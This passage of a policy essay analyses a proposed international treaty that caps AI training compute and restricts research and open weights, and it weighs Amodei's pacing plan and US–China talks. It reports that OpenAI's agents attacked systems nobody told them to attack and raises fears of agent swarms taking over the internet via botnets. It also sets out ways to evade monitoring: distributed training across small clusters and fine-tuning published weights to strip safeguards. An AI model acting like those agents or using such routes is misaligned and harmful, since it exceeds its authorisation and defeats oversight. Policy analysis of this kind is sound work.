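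Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴.

"Smaller models" here means smaller than the leading open models of 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the upper limit allows, and gpt-oss-120b took about five times as much. Scher and colleagues set the limit below these models to leave room for better algorithms. A university could still train a model with 7 billion weights on about 240 billion tokens without permission, and presumably publish it. Anything much larger would need permission from both the US and Chinese governments, which people who value open models for their independence from large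 powers would not welcome.

### Stricter rules for papers than for small models

The draft restricts published research much more. Members would have to prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, and nobody could publish, teach or fund it. The ban would probably cover DeepSeek's paper on GRPO and Moonshot's on Attention Residuals. Research on a particular use of AI, such as diagnosing disease, would still be allowed as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

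Krakovna considered papers safer to publish than code, because a recipient still has to build the system. Scher and colleagues have a reason to consider papers less safe, since a better training method lets everyone build more capable models within the limit, while a small model's weights give people only that model.

This would be difficult to enforce in the United States. Scher and colleagues compare it to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. Courts haven't settled whether that law is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that wanted to explain the hydrogen bomb. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects AI algorithms, even if it doesn't protect weights. But Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have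 the skills for the restricted research, so a government could at least talk to most of them.

### Whether states would rather hold back

A treaty like this also needs governments to prefer it to racing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that they should. They adopt, for the sake of argument, the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive. On those assumptions, racing has three dangers:

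1. A rival that expects to become defenceless has a reason to attack the project before it is finished.
2. Developers in a hurry may lose control of a system that, by assumption, could defeat a great power's army.
3. If they keep control, whoever runs the system gains more power than a democracy could check.

A state that takes these dangers seriously would rather have mutual restraint than win the race, and will race only if it expects others to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Some invented payoffs show how it works:

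| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is better when p is above two-thirds. Inspections can raise p, and they can also reveal cheating early enough for the state that held back to respond. If responding early raises that state's worst payoff from 0 to 1, the threshold for p falls to one-half.

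Changing the 3 in the table to a 5 would produce a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing no matter what the other does. Trust would then be useless without penalties for cheating. Which game governments are playing depends on what their leaders believe. Katzke and Futerman don't try to prove their assumptions, and they accept that AGI, unlike superintelligence, might benefit a state mainly by spreading through its economy. A government that expects this has good reason to keep developing AGI even if its rival stops.

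They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That looks doubtful in 2026, when companies use the same data centres to serve customers and develop their next models. A compute threshold helps because inspectors don't have to judge what a training run is for. Open release makes the trust problem harder if it enables more groups to build AGI, because each government then has to trust more than one rival.

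### Amodei's slower pace

Amodei wants to slow AI development without capping it permanently. In September 2026 he said that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and OpenAI's agents had attacked systems that nobody told them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

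*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests that would also leave models below a threshold unrestricted. He wrote that whether open models are more dangerous should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". His threshold is based on a model's abilities and applies before release, whereas MIRI's is based on computation and applies before training.

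A limit based on ability keeps working as algorithms improve, because a model that becomes dangerous with a tenth of the usual computation still fails the test. But somebody has to know the model exists and suspect that it needs testing, which is harder if a small exempt developer made it. Testing before release also comes too late if the developer loses control of the model, or of its weights, during training.

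The liability rule Amodei favors could also affect open developers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports Amodei's argument that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Under such a rule, a court might decide that publishing a dangerous model with safeguards anyone can remove was careless. That possibility would give American developers a strong reason not to publish such models, but would matter less to developers with no American assets.

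Lifland (2026) criticizes the plan in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. Even Amodei's extra year or two is longer than the current lead over the best Chinese open-weight models, so it would require either an agreement or chip controls that slowed China a great deal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic itself as concluding that leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop together and be able to verify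 that the others had stopped.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic is ahead in the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026), who builds AI infrastructure, proposes a law that would require companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. He thinks this would slow frontier development, and it might, since a company that gives away each model has less to spend on the next. But he exempts internal models, so the law would reward a company for keeping its best system to itself and using it for research, the kind of self-improvement Amodei fears most.

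### How quickly better algorithms erode the line

A fixed compute line allows more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a model takes C operations to train and the limit is L, an equally capable model fits under the limit after:

years = log(C ÷ L) ÷ log(3)

DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times MIRI's upper limit. The formula gives 1.26 years, or 15 months.

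| Computation needed today | Time until it falls below 10²⁴ (allowed with approval) | Time until it falls below 10²² (no approval needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁴ | 8 months | 4.8 years |
| 4 × 10²⁴ (DeepSeek-R1) | 15 months | 5.5 years |
| 10²⁵ | 25 months | 6.3 years |
| 10²⁶ | 50 months | 8.4 years |

A model just above the limit could therefore be legal, with approval, within a year, while one that took a hundred times the limit would have to wait about four years.

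Efficiency won't improve this smoothly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2. Another advance of that size would immediately bring a model as good as R1 below the upper limit. AI that helps with research could also make efficiency improve faster. If it improved ninefold each year, all the times in the table would halve.

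The treaty could also slow efficiency gains. Researchers often need large runs to find out whether a method works at scale, and the treaty would forbid those runs as well as the research. If efficiency improved by only 50% a year, it would take about three and a half years before a model at R1's level could be trained under the upper limit. The best argument for MIRI's research ban is that without it, the ban on large training runs would gain much less time.

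### What lowering the line would do to open research

Governments could instead keep the research open and lower the limits. To hold ability constant, they would have to cut each limit to a third every year. Scher and colleagues point out that the cluster size that inspectors have to watch for would shrink at the same rate.

| Years after the agreement | Forbidden above | Approval needed above | Largest unmonitored cluster, in H100s |
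|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 3.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.2 |

After three years, a single H100 would be too powerful to own without monitoring. After four, the limit would be roughly the power of a good gaming card. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

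The effect on open research would depend on whether people train models from scratch. Each model in O'Brien and colleagues' data-filtering experiment took about this many operations:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²²

This safety research would need approval from the first day, and the inspectors would have to accept the filtering method, because selecting training data is one of the techniques the draft controls. After about three and a half years, the falling limits would make it illegal to train such a model without an exemption. Fine-tuning would be less restricted. Even in the fourth year, a researcher could fine-tune an existing model with 14 billion weights on more than a billion tokens without approval, though probably on rented chips in a monitored data centre. Turner and Soligo's group could therefore have continued much of their work.

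Under a limit on training compute, publishing training methods openly makes it harder to keep small models open. The more people publish about training models with less compute, the lower the limit has to be, and the fewer models anyone can build freely.

### Training published models further

A developer can also get around the line by starting from published weights, because somebody else has already paid for most of the training. MIRI's cap of 10²³ operations on further training is meant to prevent this. Suppose that a published model uses 50 billion weights for each token. The cap would allow about 330 billion tokens of further training, and the first 33 billion wouldn't even need approval:

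10²² ÷ (6 × 5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁰

The unmonitored allowance is about eight times as many tokens as Epoch AI thought enough to distil R1, so a small group could teach a strong published model a good deal without telling anyone. O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens in trying to restore dangerous knowledge, which is less than 1% of the allowance. The cap would make it hard to build a new generation of models on published weights, but it would do little to stop people from removing safeguards.

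Developers could also evade the rules by spreading the work over many sites. If 50 groups each had 16 H100s, their combined hardware could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days, or a month if half the capacity was lost to coordination. The chips would cost about $25 million, and each site would be small enough to be hard to find. Linking them would break MIRI's rules, which count chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but the violation would be hard to detect. Ordinary training needs very fast links between chips, but researchers are developing methods that exchange data less often, so the draft would restrict research on distributed training.

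### Models published before an agreement

Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty couldn't stop people from using weights that are already public. In mid-2025, they counted 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, many of them open. Stronger ones have come out since.

The draft's rule on hardware might still restrict where people run the largest models. Its limit of 16 H100s applies to memory as well as speed, and that many H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per weight, Muse Spark Open's 816 billion weights fit within that limit, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion don't. Read literally, the draft would require a hospital that ran Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own machines to put those machines in a declared facility, though somebody who secretly ran the model on a few desktop computers would be hard to catch.

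The more serious problem is that those models might themselves help with AI research. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that running existing AI could speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so their draft concentrates on training. They warned that once a model could do substantial AI research or cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its use too, which would be far more invasive. Amodei now says AI's contribution to AI research is the main reason for faster progress. If open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only a few months, people may soon be able to download models that can contribute this much, if they can't already.

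Negotiating a ban could give developers a reason to publish their best models before it took effect, because a treaty couldn't recall weights that were already public. Governments could reduce this incentive by freezing new releases of frontier weights when talks began.

### States that don't join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped under an agreement they didn't enforce elsewhere, the next competitor would probably reach their level in a couple of years. Published weights and methods would help it get there sooner.

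They would therefore deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement, while members could keep theirs under supervision. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project by other means. Controlling chips is the strongest part of this plan because nobody can download a chip. That control weakens as more countries learn to make their own, as China has begun to do.

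The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed and built weapons, and North Korea withdrew. Scher and colleagues think even one exception would be too many for superintelligence. That gives members a reason to use force, which revives the danger of war that Katzke and Futerman hoped an agreement would prevent.

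### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, after talks, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which Amodei welcomed. The channel could prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Neither measure limits compute or requires either government to slow down or admit inspectors.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in December that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to China's account, the countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included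 this. The reports don't mention any limit on training or rule about publishing weights.

The two countries' aims may also be hard to reconcile. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so he thinks the United States should be ready to threaten throttling, presumably of China's AI development, and to give it up in exchange for a mutual deal. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that hold it back. Chinese officials could reasonably see this as an offer of second place. MIRI's draft would give up the American lead, which might make it easier for Beijing to accept but harder for Washington.

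Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept the whole agreement at once. They plan to introduce it in stages, starting with steps to build confidence and share information. The September incident channel is similar in scope to those first steps.
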